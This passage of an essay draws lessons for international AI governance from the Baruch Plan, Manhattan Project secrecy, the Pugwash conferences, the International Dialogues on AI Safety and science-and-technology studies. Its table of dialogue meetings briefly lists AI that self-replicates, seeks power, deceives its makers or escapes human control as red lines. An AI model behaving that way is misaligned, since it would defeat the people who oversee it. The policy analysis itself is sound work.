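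Confusion and vanity mattered too, but probably less. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto. Critics such as Acheson and Wallace considered it irrelevant because other states could respond to a treaty violation as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the two powers.

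Summerscales gives Baruch a larger part in the failure, reporting that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but rejected Baruch's version at once. Baruch's changes did make the plan easier to refuse. But when *Pravda* first attacked it in detail, the newspaper focused on the plan's stages and asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Baruch had inherited that feature from the earlier report. Stalin seems unlikely to have accepted that report either, since it would also have put foreign-run plants and inspectors inside the Soviet Union.

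### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe worked mainly from historians' books and articles, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, along with some original documents. They arranged their findings as general lessons, each followed by the history behind it. They wrote mostly about the United States because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions.

Their first lesson is that proposals that normally seem naive can become government policy. They name two conditions that help, both present in 1945: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense that ordinary politics has broken down. "Realists", who see international politics as a contest for power, generally thought cooperation on the bomb was futile, yet some backed international control because it was popular, because they could blame Moscow if it failed, or because it kept atomic policy within their own department.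 Their support was valuable because they held high office, but it was weak, and Truman had lost interest by mid-1946.

Groves controlled who knew what and used this to win arguments. His twenty-year estimate rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, so few people could question it. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough ore and build a bomb much sooner, but security rules kept them from making the case. The armed forces were also badly informed. In January 1946 military planners assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs for an attack on 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had only about seven even at the end of that year.

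Secrecy also made the public easier to frighten. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets, and support for international control fell sharply. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that secrecy sometimes helps cooperation by letting leaders make offers that a hostile public would punish, as Nixon did with China. Their case against secrecy is strongest for decisions inside a government, where they can show who lacked which facts.

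Public opinion pushed in both directions, and politicians could find support in it for almost any policy. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit himself to international control before his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. But in September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council, and 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs.

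Zaidi and Dafoe recommend giving technical experts a central role, provided they learn some politics. The atomic scientists predicted the arrival of a Soviet bomb far better than Groves, and without Oppenheimer there would have been no detailed plan. But Truman disliked Oppenheimer and kept him at a distance, and the diplomat George Kennan found the scientists' political innocence almost comic. In 1946 the scientists also spent more effort on keeping American atomic energy under civilian control than on examining the international plan. The denaturing episode weakens the recommendation somewhat, because the error came from the expert everyone else depended on. It better supports consulting several experts who can check one another.

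Lastly, Zaidi and Dafoe found that people can come to consider even the most violent alternatives. Several American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell considered an attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Public weariness with war, the small American stockpile and ignorance of where the Soviet plants were helped to prevent one. That ignorance is relevant to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which assumes that states can find a rival's AI projects and damage them in time.

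### Secrecy and lead time

Six years before Zaidi and Dafoe, Katja Grace examined a story that appeals to people who worry about AI, in which Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons years in advance and reduced the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Shulman's Singularity Institute, published her study. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found Szilard's predictions impressive but the effects of his actions mixed.

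Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. Patents normally make ideas public, so in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, what this one was meant to achieve. She concluded that Szilard may have wanted to keep the technology secret or to alert the military, and that the patent achieved neither.

Szilard had more success in persuading physicists to withhold results. This effort largely ended in 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Its publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Voluntary secrecy lasts only while everyone who has the result agrees to it, and the research pause before the biologists' Asilomar conference of 1975 had the same weakness. Grace judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation,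 but that this may have mattered little, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) covered the whole Manhattan Project. He treated the war as something like a natural experiment, since five major powers worked on the same problem and only one solved it in time. He found that attempts at secrecy sometimes gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had vanished from the journals. After the war, Soviet readers compared two editions of an official American report and learned of a problem in running reactors from a sentence that had been deleted from one of them.

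Open publication did not always help rivals. At Szilard's urging, Enrico Fermi withheld his finding that graphite worked well in reactors. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord is unsure whether Fermi's silence made any difference, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

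The most important secret may have been that a bomb was possible at all. Ord compared the early nuclear programmes to an auction in which every bidder pays but only those who bid enough get anything. A government that doesn't know how much is enough will hesitate to bid. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. Any laboratory that demonstrates what it has built gives away the same kind of secret.

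Ord concluded that AI safety research has to happen alongside the rest of AI development, not just before AI reaches general intelligence, as some people had suggested. Ord pointed out that key ideas leaked from the American and British atomic projects between about two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. An AI developer with equally good security would therefore have rivals just behind it and almost no time to spare for safety work.

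The nuclear record supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Soviet spies had a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb by October 1945, three months after the first test, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949. It still had to build the factories, which were expensive. Separating uranium isotopes took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. How much a leak would shorten a lead in AI depends on what is stolen. A rival that steals a training method still needs the chips and electricity to use it, whereas one that steals a finished model avoids most of the expense. Ord acknowledged that Soviet spying benefited from unusual conditions, especially the many communist sympathisers in Western universities. His advice is still sensible as a precaution, since a developer cannot know in advance how large its lead will be.

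Grace and Ord also agree that the 1939 letter in which Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted Roosevelt had less effect than people suppose. It led to a committee, but Grace found no sign that the committee caused the bomb project's later acceleration. Ord credits much of that acceleration to Mark Oliphant, a physicist who flew in from Britain to ask why the Americans were ignoring a British report on the bomb. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe cited Grace's study when he asked what might serve as an "Einstein-Szilard letter" for AI.

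### Dafoe's four institutional models

In the same agenda, Dafoe drew on the atomic plans for institutional designs. He described four kinds of international institution that might prevent or end an AI race, each more powerful than the last.

| Model | What the institution does | Nearest atomic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Standards agency | Sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance | The standard-setting work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
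| Verification agency | Also checks compliance, rules on violations and authorises states to impose sanctions | The IAEA as a whole |
| Enforcement agency | Has enough power of its own to make states comply | Baruch's punishments without a veto |
| Development authority | Controls the dangerous materials itself and has a monopoly on the technology | The Atomic Development Authority |

Dafoe himself named the IAEA and the Atomic Development Authority, and compared the verification agency to the World Trade Organization. He gave no precedent for the enforcement agency, for which Baruch's plan is only a rough match. He considered a standards agency feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A development authority would require a global AI project outside the control of the great powers, and he warned that its designers would have to reassure those powers and guard against a slide into tyranny.

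Dafoe expected international cooperation to begin with norms, move on to weak treaties and end in institutions. In atomic diplomacy, governments instead began with the most ambitious model, failed, and in 1957 created the IAEA, which inspects nuclear materials but does not own the world's supply. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had proposed ownership because they thought inspection could not do the job, so they would have rejected the idea that a verification agency is a milder version of a development authority. The IAEA's record partly supports their view, since countries such as India received help with peaceful nuclear energy and later built weapons. Someone who wants to start with standards and inspections for AI therefore has to explain why inspection would work better this time, or why it is worth having even if it sometimes fails.

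The agenda also lists conditions that make cooperation more likely, including a strong shared interest, trust, agreement on what compliance means, easy verification and little danger if the other side cheats. The 1946 negotiators had almost none of these. Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other fields on verification and the danger of cheating, but possibly better on shared interest, if governments came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to everyone's survival. He listed the failure of the Baruch Plan as something still to learn from, so AI scholars borrowed the models before they studied the history in detail.

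### What one failure can teach

Zaidi and Dafoe warned that the episode is in some ways a single observation, because one large shock might have changed the result. They advised readers to rely less on the outcome than on the many smaller moments when people formed beliefs and made choices.

This caution applies to some of their lessons more than others. One case is enough to show that governments can take radical proposals seriously, but not to show which conditions were necessary. The bomb appeared at the end of a catastrophic war and had just destroyed two cities, and historians cannot tell whether the proposals would have got a hearing if one of these facts had been different. Their advice to look for officials close to retirement, who may want a legacy and have little to lose, is based mainly on Byrnes and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, though Byrnes also wanted to keep atomic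 policy in his own department.

Their verdict that failure was overdetermined does not fit well with the warning about a single shock. If several causes were each enough to defeat the plan, most shocks would have made no difference. Both claims can hold if the shocks are limited to very large ones, such as Stalin's death, but negotiators cannot arrange such events, so the episode would then offer them little guidance.

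Some of the facts are also disputed. Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who then sent him to Churchill. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, when he had mainly made the president wonder if he was a security risk. Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement face to face. They also date Bohr's meeting with Churchill three months before the one with Roosevelt, which does not fit Ord's sequence. Historians also differ on whether Soviet spying did much to harden American policy, and on whether Baruch was vain, cautious or deliberately making an offer that Moscow would refuse. A reader who thinks Baruch sabotaged the talks will conclude that AI negotiators need good faith, while one who blames the trade-off between transparency and security will want better means of verification.

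Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, took the first view and called for a large international coalition acting in good faith. Zaidi and Dafoe are less hopeful about good faith, and later events support an interest in verification. The Soviet Union kept resisting foreign inspectors for decades, but satellites, seismic stations and air sampling eventually let each side monitor the other from a distance. The trade-off that defeated the negotiators of 1946 arose partly because they lacked these tools, and they could not have waited for them. Zaidi and Dafoe expected verification to be harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

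## Scientists as go-betweens: the Pugwash conferences and later AI dialogues

After talks on international control collapsed in the late 1940s, scientists had almost no way to discuss limits on nuclear weapons with colleagues on the other side of the Cold War. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, gave them a place to do so. The conferences are the best-known example of Track II diplomacy, in which people from rival states discuss policy without representing their governments. Organisers of talks between Chinese and Western AI scientists have studied Pugwash for lessons, although historians still disagree about how much it achieved.

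### The manifesto and the first meeting

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo was much larger than expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, made the crew ill and killed one of them. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) recount in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that the accident drew attention to a weapon that governments had developed quickly and in secret. Scientists began to dispute official assurances that fallout posed little danger to health.

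Bertrand Russell, who had considered an attack on the Soviet Union in the 1940s, was the main author of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, an appeal against nuclear war. He worked closely with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the physicist who had declined to suppress his neutron results in 1939. Eleven people signed the manifesto, including Albert Einstein, and ten of them had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, lived in a communist country. The signatories warned that hydrogen bombs put the future of the human race in doubt, and they urged scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger.

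The Pugwash organisers thought scientists should act as go-betweens for two reasons. Scientists understood the weapons better than most politicians, which the organisers believed gave them a special responsibility. They also shared a language and values across borders, so they might be able to put national loyalties aside. In a declaration from the third conference, held in Austria in 1958, participants called understanding among scientists "an excellent instrument for bridging the gap between nations".

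The first meeting took place in July 1957 on the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton's estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries. They aimed to influence governments, keep a channel open between scientists, and educate the public. A small standing committee chose whom to invite, and everyone came as an individual. Discussions were private, but after each meeting the participants published a statement of findings and recommendations for politicians and the public.

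Privacy let participants concede a point without appearing to change their country's position. Because they came as individuals, a government could hear an idea without committing itself to it. But someone also had to take the idea to people in power, and the participants with the best access were often the least free to speak. Russell and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the conferences from London, could speak freely, but the British government was suspicious of them. By the early 1960s senior policymakers were attending in growing numbers, and governments began to take the meetings more seriously.

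### New ideas and trust

Supporters of Track II diplomacy say it could make rival states safer in two ways. One is by producing new policy ideas. Participants know their own government's concerns but don't have to keep to its official positions, so they can explore options that a negotiator could not mention. They take the promising ones home, where officials may adopt them.

These dialogues can also build trust. People who meet repeatedly learn who means what they say, and they may pass on information about their country's plans. If the two governments come to share some of this trust, each has less reason to expect the other to break an agreement.

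Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and use them to shape policy. In 1992 Emanuel Adler applied it to the American arms control experts of Schelling's generation. He argued that these strategists and scientists had worked out a common theory by about 1960 and that American officials adopted it. In his account, the theory then spread to the Soviet Union and helped make the ABM Treaty possible.

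Pugwash was one place where they could do so. Kraft and colleagues doubt that the conferences were an epistemic community, and think they were closer to an international non-governmental organisation. Their view is compatible with Adler's account, since scientists could pass on a theory at the conferences without having developed it there.

### How the case against missile defence may have reached Moscow

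The main study of the Soviet side is *Unarmed Forces* (1999) by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. He argues that Soviet scientists learned at Pugwash why missile defences could be dangerous and persuaded their leaders to limit them. His argument has four steps, and the evidence is weaker for those closer to the Soviet leadership.

American scientists first concluded, without Soviet help, that missile defences would speed up the arms race and reward whoever struck first. The case therefore does not support the claim that Track II talks generate new ideas, although it may show that they can transfer existing ones.

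They then had to convince their Soviet colleagues, and there is good evidence that informal meetings helped. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical. Later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. Two American scientists who knew him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. The main conferences were too short and infrequent to do this alone, but they created the personal contacts that made smaller meetings possible, including a separate Soviet–American study group on disarmament.

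Soviet scientists could also read the argument in American journals, and Evangelista found that reading helped persuade some of them to oppose missile defence. But American authors wrote about American interests. In conversation, an American could explain why limits would also benefit the Soviet Union, answer objections, and try again a few months later. A Soviet listener who had known the speaker for years also had some basis for judging whether he was sincere.

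The third step was to tell the leadership. Soviet participants and their superiors had personal and institutional ties to the leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to the prime minister, and to the small commission that dealt with arms control. At a conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the study group. Hardly any record survives of scientists making the case to leaders directly, but few records survive of any arms control advice to Soviet leaders.

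Lastly, the argument had to change what the leaders did. Soviet officials used it both in public and in private talks with the Americans, but they may have done so because they knew the Americans would like it. They could also have learned it from American officials during the negotiations. And Brezhnev wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations.

Whether the argument from Pugwash influenced Soviet leaders depends largely on what they thought of their own missile defences by about 1970. If their advisers had told them that the technology would never work, they had little to lose by giving it up and would probably have signed regardless of what the scientists said. They would have needed a reason to give it up if they still had hopes for it, and the Pugwash argument is the best candidate. The surviving evidence does not show which was true. Nixon was not persuaded by the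 argument, so possibly neither government acted on it.

The participants came to trust each other, but this trust seems to have stayed among the scientists. There is no sign that either government used Pugwash to tell the other about its missile defence plans, or that officials trusted each other more because their scientists did. The scientists' trust mattered mainly because it made the Americans more persuasive.

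### Propaganda and the choice of a famous case

Pugwash alone cannot show how often Track II dialogues succeed, which a funder needs to know. It is a famous success, and people remember few of the dialogues that led nowhere. There are still reasonable grounds for studying it. It is one of the largest and longest-running programmes of its kind, and a single case can help show how such talks gain influence. It also helps show how big a success can be, which matters to a funder if most of the good from such talks comes from a few big successes.

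Critics have also charged that Western scientists who campaigned for arms control were unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The Soviet government did hope to use Pugwash for propaganda, and it controlled who could attend and monitored what they said. Kraft and colleagues report that the governments of China and Czechoslovakia likewise vetted their delegates, gave them instructions, and questioned them afterwards. Western governments also used scientific exchange for their own purposes, which may have included gathering intelligence.

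The Soviet state's close supervision of its delegates is a strong objection to the idea that participants spoke only for themselves. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an American idea about missile defence changed Soviet minds, because supervision also gave the delegates' arguments a way to reach the leadership. By the mid-1960s the Soviet authorities had loosened their control over the delegation, but they still followed its discussions, and a KGB agent who attended could have reported them to the leadership.

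The organisers also struggled to stay neutral. Eaton paid for three of the first five conferences, but the American public came to see his campaigning as pro-Soviet, and the standing committee broke with him in Pugwash's third year. Rotblat then ran the conferences on what he called a "shoestring" budget. In the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences usually paid, which brought stability and closer ties to governments.

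Pugwash also moved some way from the manifesto. Its participants came to accept deterrence as a basis for disarmament talks. Critics in Japan thought this turned a balance of terror into a principle of peace. By 1962 the conference had grown to 175 people, and its members were working within the strategic debate that Russell had wanted to replace.

Kraft and fellow historians think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made decisions, and may have influenced those decisions directly. Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev both acknowledged its work, and Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But many records remain classified, and praise from statesmen is poor evidence of what caused their decisions.

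### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023, four computer scientists brought together colleagues from China and the West at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which had met five times by mid-2026.

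| Meeting | Main subject | What the participants called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks from advanced AI | Coordinated research and policy |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" for AI development | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
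| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI and loss of human control | Testing before and after release, red lines that outsiders can check |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Protection of critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards, better testing |

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, signed at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, explicitly draws the comparison with the Cold War. It says that scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needs to coordinate again. Few historians of Pugwash would make so firm a claim about the scientists' role.

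Later statements described institutions in more detail. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice signatories wanted developers to show their national authorities that new systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. Countries could enforce common standards by making market access depend on compliance. These proposals resemble Dafoe's standards and verification agencies more than anything in the Russell–Einstein Manifesto.

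The London meeting, held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April, shifted its focus from AI escaping control to people misusing it (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The signatories expected that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). Rival governments may find this threat easier to discuss than a race between themselves, because both would be targets.

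### Lessons that organisers took from Pugwash

On the day of the first dialogue, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), with advice for people planning such meetings. Guest, Aird and Heide credited three past series of events as sources: Pugwash, which they considered the most relevant; the biologists' Asilomar conference of 1975; and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They also used handbooks on Track II diplomacy and their own experience. Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so at least one person behind the dialogues had studied the Cold War precedent closely.

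Some of the advice repeats Pugwash's rules. Participants may use what they hear but should not reveal who said it. They should work on questions together instead of negotiating, and technical questions are a good place to start because they more often have right answers. Guest and colleagues told organisers to find non-partisan funding, citing the damage that Eaton's money had done. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from AI companies. Guest and colleagues also advised organisers to allow time for socialising, invite people from third countries, and make sure participants understand how little influence some of them have over their own institutions. Otherwise a scientist may seem insincere when her employer does the opposite of what she recommended.

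Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American ones, as Soviet delegates had. They did not see these ties as a reason to exclude Chinese participants, but warned that the ties might limit what those participants could say and affect how others understood them. The missile defence case suggests that such ties could also be an advantage if participants can change their minds in private.

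Pugwash offers less help with the danger that safety discussions will reveal how to build more capable systems. A physicist could explain why missile defences were destabilising without revealing how to build a missile, whereas AI researchers who discuss how to make a system safe may give away how to make it more powerful. That could speed up development or discourage their employers from sending anyone. Guest and colleagues recommended rules against sharing technical specifics and a focus on conceptual questions. This is in tension with their advice to encourage technical discussion, and organisers have to find topics that can be discussed in useful detail without helping a competitor.

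Guest and colleagues were unsure whether organisers should publish attendees' names. Secrecy protects participants from accusations of dealing with an adversary, but publishing well-known names gives the conclusions weight. IDAIS publishes the names of its signatories, which makes its statements more prominent but probably excludes some people whose governments or employers would object.

### Effects on policy so far

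On the second day of the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the AI safety group FAR.AI, says that officials "expressed enthusiasm", which is far short of a decision. FAR.AI's head took part in the dialogue. IDAIS participants met officials and executives again in Shanghai in 2025.

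The best circumstantial case for the dialogues' influence involves China's national body for AI safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank whose president signed the Venice statement, names three people who pushed for it over several years: Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. All three have taken part in IDAIS. But Carnegie traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, several years before the first dialogue. International discussion may have strengthened their position without giving them the idea.

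No public evidence shows that IDAIS influenced the official dialogue on AI that China and the United States announced in 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the dialogue aimed to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and the London signatories had warned of much the same thing that spring. But both governments had their own reasons to worry about hackers and terrorists, just as Brezhnev had his own reasons to want a treaty. To show that IDAIS made a difference, researchers would need to find officials who changed their position after hearing from participants.

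Scientific and official channels have also begun to overlap. In May 2026 researchers met in Singapore for an exchange on AI safety. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists all four founders of IDAIS on its steering committee, alongside an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Contributors spoke as individuals, under the same rule that Pugwash adopted in 1957.

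### Experts who work for companies

Governments owned the bombs that Pugwash participants discussed, and could act directly if scientists persuaded them. Private companies, however, build most of the leading AI systems and employ many of the people who understand them best. People from these companies took part in IDAIS from early on. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a research head at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and an Anthropic researcher signed the one from Venice.

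For talks between the United States and China, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended that the American government work closely with AI developers, because they know their products best, while remaining aware of their interests. Diplomats who do not consult developers may spend their time on imaginary dangers or miss real ones, but an agreement made with developers' help may suit the companies involved. A developer could sincerely favour a safety rule that also burdens its competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or competitive advantage was the main motive.

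Eaton's money damaged Pugwash's reputation even though he did not write its conclusions. Paying a participant's salary creates a closer tie than funding a conference. An employee also finds it harder to speak as an individual when much of what she knows is confidential and her employer's value depends on the rules under discussion. Soviet delegates faced worse penalties for disagreeing with their government, but everyone present knew it was pressuring them.

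Company employees have also begun to make their own appeals. In July 2026, people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Nobel laureates and nuclear experts at a conference on AI and nuclear war at the Pope's summer residence. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the participants called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into the command of nuclear weapons. They ended British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration* by repeating the 1955 appeal to remember our humanity and forget the rest.

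Later that month 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. Clarke called the request vague, and it included no binding limits.

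Unlike the scientists at Pugwash, who tried to change a rival state's policy by convincing its experts in private, the signatories publicly addressed their own government about a race in which their employers were competing. Their warning is credible partly because it goes against their employers' interest in moving fast. Private dialogues are better suited to exploring whether Chinese developers would accept similar limits, since a public petition in the United States cannot establish this.

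## Steering technology early and in public: science and technology studies

Pugwash delegates, the scientists who signed the IDAIS statements and the company employees who petitioned Washington in 2026 all spoke as experts. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) question whether experts should have so much say. They argue that no technology has to develop in one particular way, and that designers settle political questions, often without noticing, when they choose one version over another. They conclude that the people who will live with the result should help choose it while the choice is still open.

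The claim about paths comes from detailed histories of inventions. In the 1980s, a group of sociologists and historians studied how familiar objects took their present form, using an approach they called social constructivism. The bicycle became their standard example. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast, while other riders wanted a safer machine. The low, chain-driven bicycle won only after years in which different groups wanted different designs, and nobody could have said at the start which one would become standard.

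### Politics in bridges and tomato fields

The American political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case that design embeds political choices. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980), he defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and described devices that owners had used to settle disputes. In one example, Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory in the mid-1880s, for about $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. But unskilled workers could run them, so by then he had replaced the skilled men who had organised the union.

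Winner's most famous example has held up less well. Drawing on a biography of the New York planner Robert Moses, he wrote that Moses built about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island to keep buses off his parkways, and so keep out the poor and black New Yorkers who had no cars. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the parkways were closed to buses anyway. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Allan Dafoe called the story "alleged".

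Winner's argument doesn't depend on anyone intending harm, though, as his account of the mechanical tomato harvester shows. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine and bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to withstand it. It saved growers five to seven dollars a ton, but each harvester cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs, but nobody accused the inventors of intending these effects.

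Lawyers for a group of farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting the charge would force it to stop all research with any practical use. That was an exaggeration, but it points to a real difficulty for STS. Nearly every useful invention harms somebody, so a public that wants a say in how technology is designed also needs a way to decide which harms justify a design change.

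The harvester's makers could have built it differently, perhaps for small farms. Winner thought some technologies allow no such choice, and he called these inherently political. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command, whoever owns it. He feared that nuclear power based on recycled plutonium would bring background checks and covert surveillance, because governments would do almost anything to stop terrorists from stealing the fuel. He thought that whether solar power suited a decentralised democracy, as its supporters claimed, would depend on how people built and organised it.

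This distinction affects where to intervene. The design details of a flexible technology are worth contesting, but when a technology is inherently political, the decision that matters is whether to adopt it at all. Someone who thinks advanced AI resembles the bomb will ask whether anyone should build it. The comparison with the harvester leads instead to questions about who pays for it and whom it is designed to serve. Winner allowed that a single system could have features of both kinds.

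### The Collingridge dilemma

Winner thought that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before money, equipment and habit fix it in place. That same year David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology*: most of this freedom is gone by the time anyone knows the technology's effects.

Leaded petrol illustrates the dilemma. When oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s, they could have switched to another additive fairly cheaply. Some doctors objected, but good evidence that low exposure harms children's brains came only decades later. By then, carmakers had designed engines for leaded fuel and refiners had built plants to make it, and governments took many years to phase it out.

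Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless for most new technologies, so he concentrated on the second half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established. He argued that decision-makers should assume they will be wrong, choose options that are easy to reverse, and watch for signs of error.

Suppose a country may need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity, or only half that. It can build one large plant for £1,000 million, or ten small ones for £120 million each, stopping when it has enough. If the country needs all the power, the small plants cost £1,200 million, which is £200 million more than the large one. If it needs only half, it stops after five and spends £600 million, saving £400 million. When $p$ is the probability that it needs all the power, the small plants have the lower expected cost if

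$$1200p + 600(1-p) < 1000, \qquad \text{that is, if } p < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

So a planner should pay extra for flexibility unless she is more than two-thirds sure of the forecast. Collingridge doubted that planners facing a new technology can honestly state such a probability, and he thought their ignorance was itself a reason to keep options open.

His remedy has drawbacks that the example doesn't show. A flexible option may perform worse, and a firm that keeps its options open may lose to one that commits. The remedy also helps little when the first mistake could be irreversible, because it relies on learning from mistakes and correcting them. Researchers have nevertheless returned to his work. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reviewed it in light of later concerns about accountability and public engagement, and connected it to responsible innovation.

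### Humility and anticipation

Collingridge wrote mainly about making decisions under ignorance, while Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar at Harvard, was more concerned with whose knowledge counts. In a 2003 essay she criticised methods such as risk assessment and cost–benefit analysis, which she called "technologies of hubris". These methods produce precise answers about the effects that experts can measure, and draw attention away from other effects. An analyst could have calculated the harvester's saving per ton correctly without asking what would happen to 3,400 growers.

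Jasanoff wanted officials to supplement these methods with "technologies of humility", by which she meant habits of inquiry. They cover four matters: framing, or how people define the problem; vulnerability, or who is likely to be hurt and what in their circumstances exposes them; distribution, or who gains and who loses; and learning, or how a society draws lessons from experience when several explanations fit the same events. Framing matters because a badly framed question gets a useless answer. She thought citizens should take part in all four because they often know things about their own lives that experts do not.

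Her essay deals more with which questions to ask than with when to ask them or what to do with the answers. A year earlier, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz had proposed a more practical programme called real-time technology assessment. Earlier assessors, based mainly in offices that advised legislatures, usually studied a technology from outside. Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work alongside the laboratories. The social scientists would study comparable past technologies, map current research, follow public opinion as it formed, and bring scientists and citizens together to consider possible futures. Researchers could then adjust their work as they went.

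Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, became the test case for this approach. The US government was spending heavily on it, few products existed yet, and officials had just seen the European public reject genetically modified food. A 2003 law required the national nanotechnology programme to seek public input, and the National Science Foundation later paid for a centre at Arizona State University, which Guston directed. Its staff wrote scenarios, organised citizens' panels and placed social scientists in laboratories, who regularly asked researchers why they did things one way rather than another. These conversations sometimes led researchers to change their work.

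Guston called the broader approach anticipatory governance. In a 2014 article he described it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies while that is still possible. It combines foresight, public engagement and the integration of social questions into laboratory work. Anticipation here means preparing for the future, much as physical training does, rather than predicting it. People who have practised thinking about several futures should respond better to whatever happens, even if they did not imagine it.

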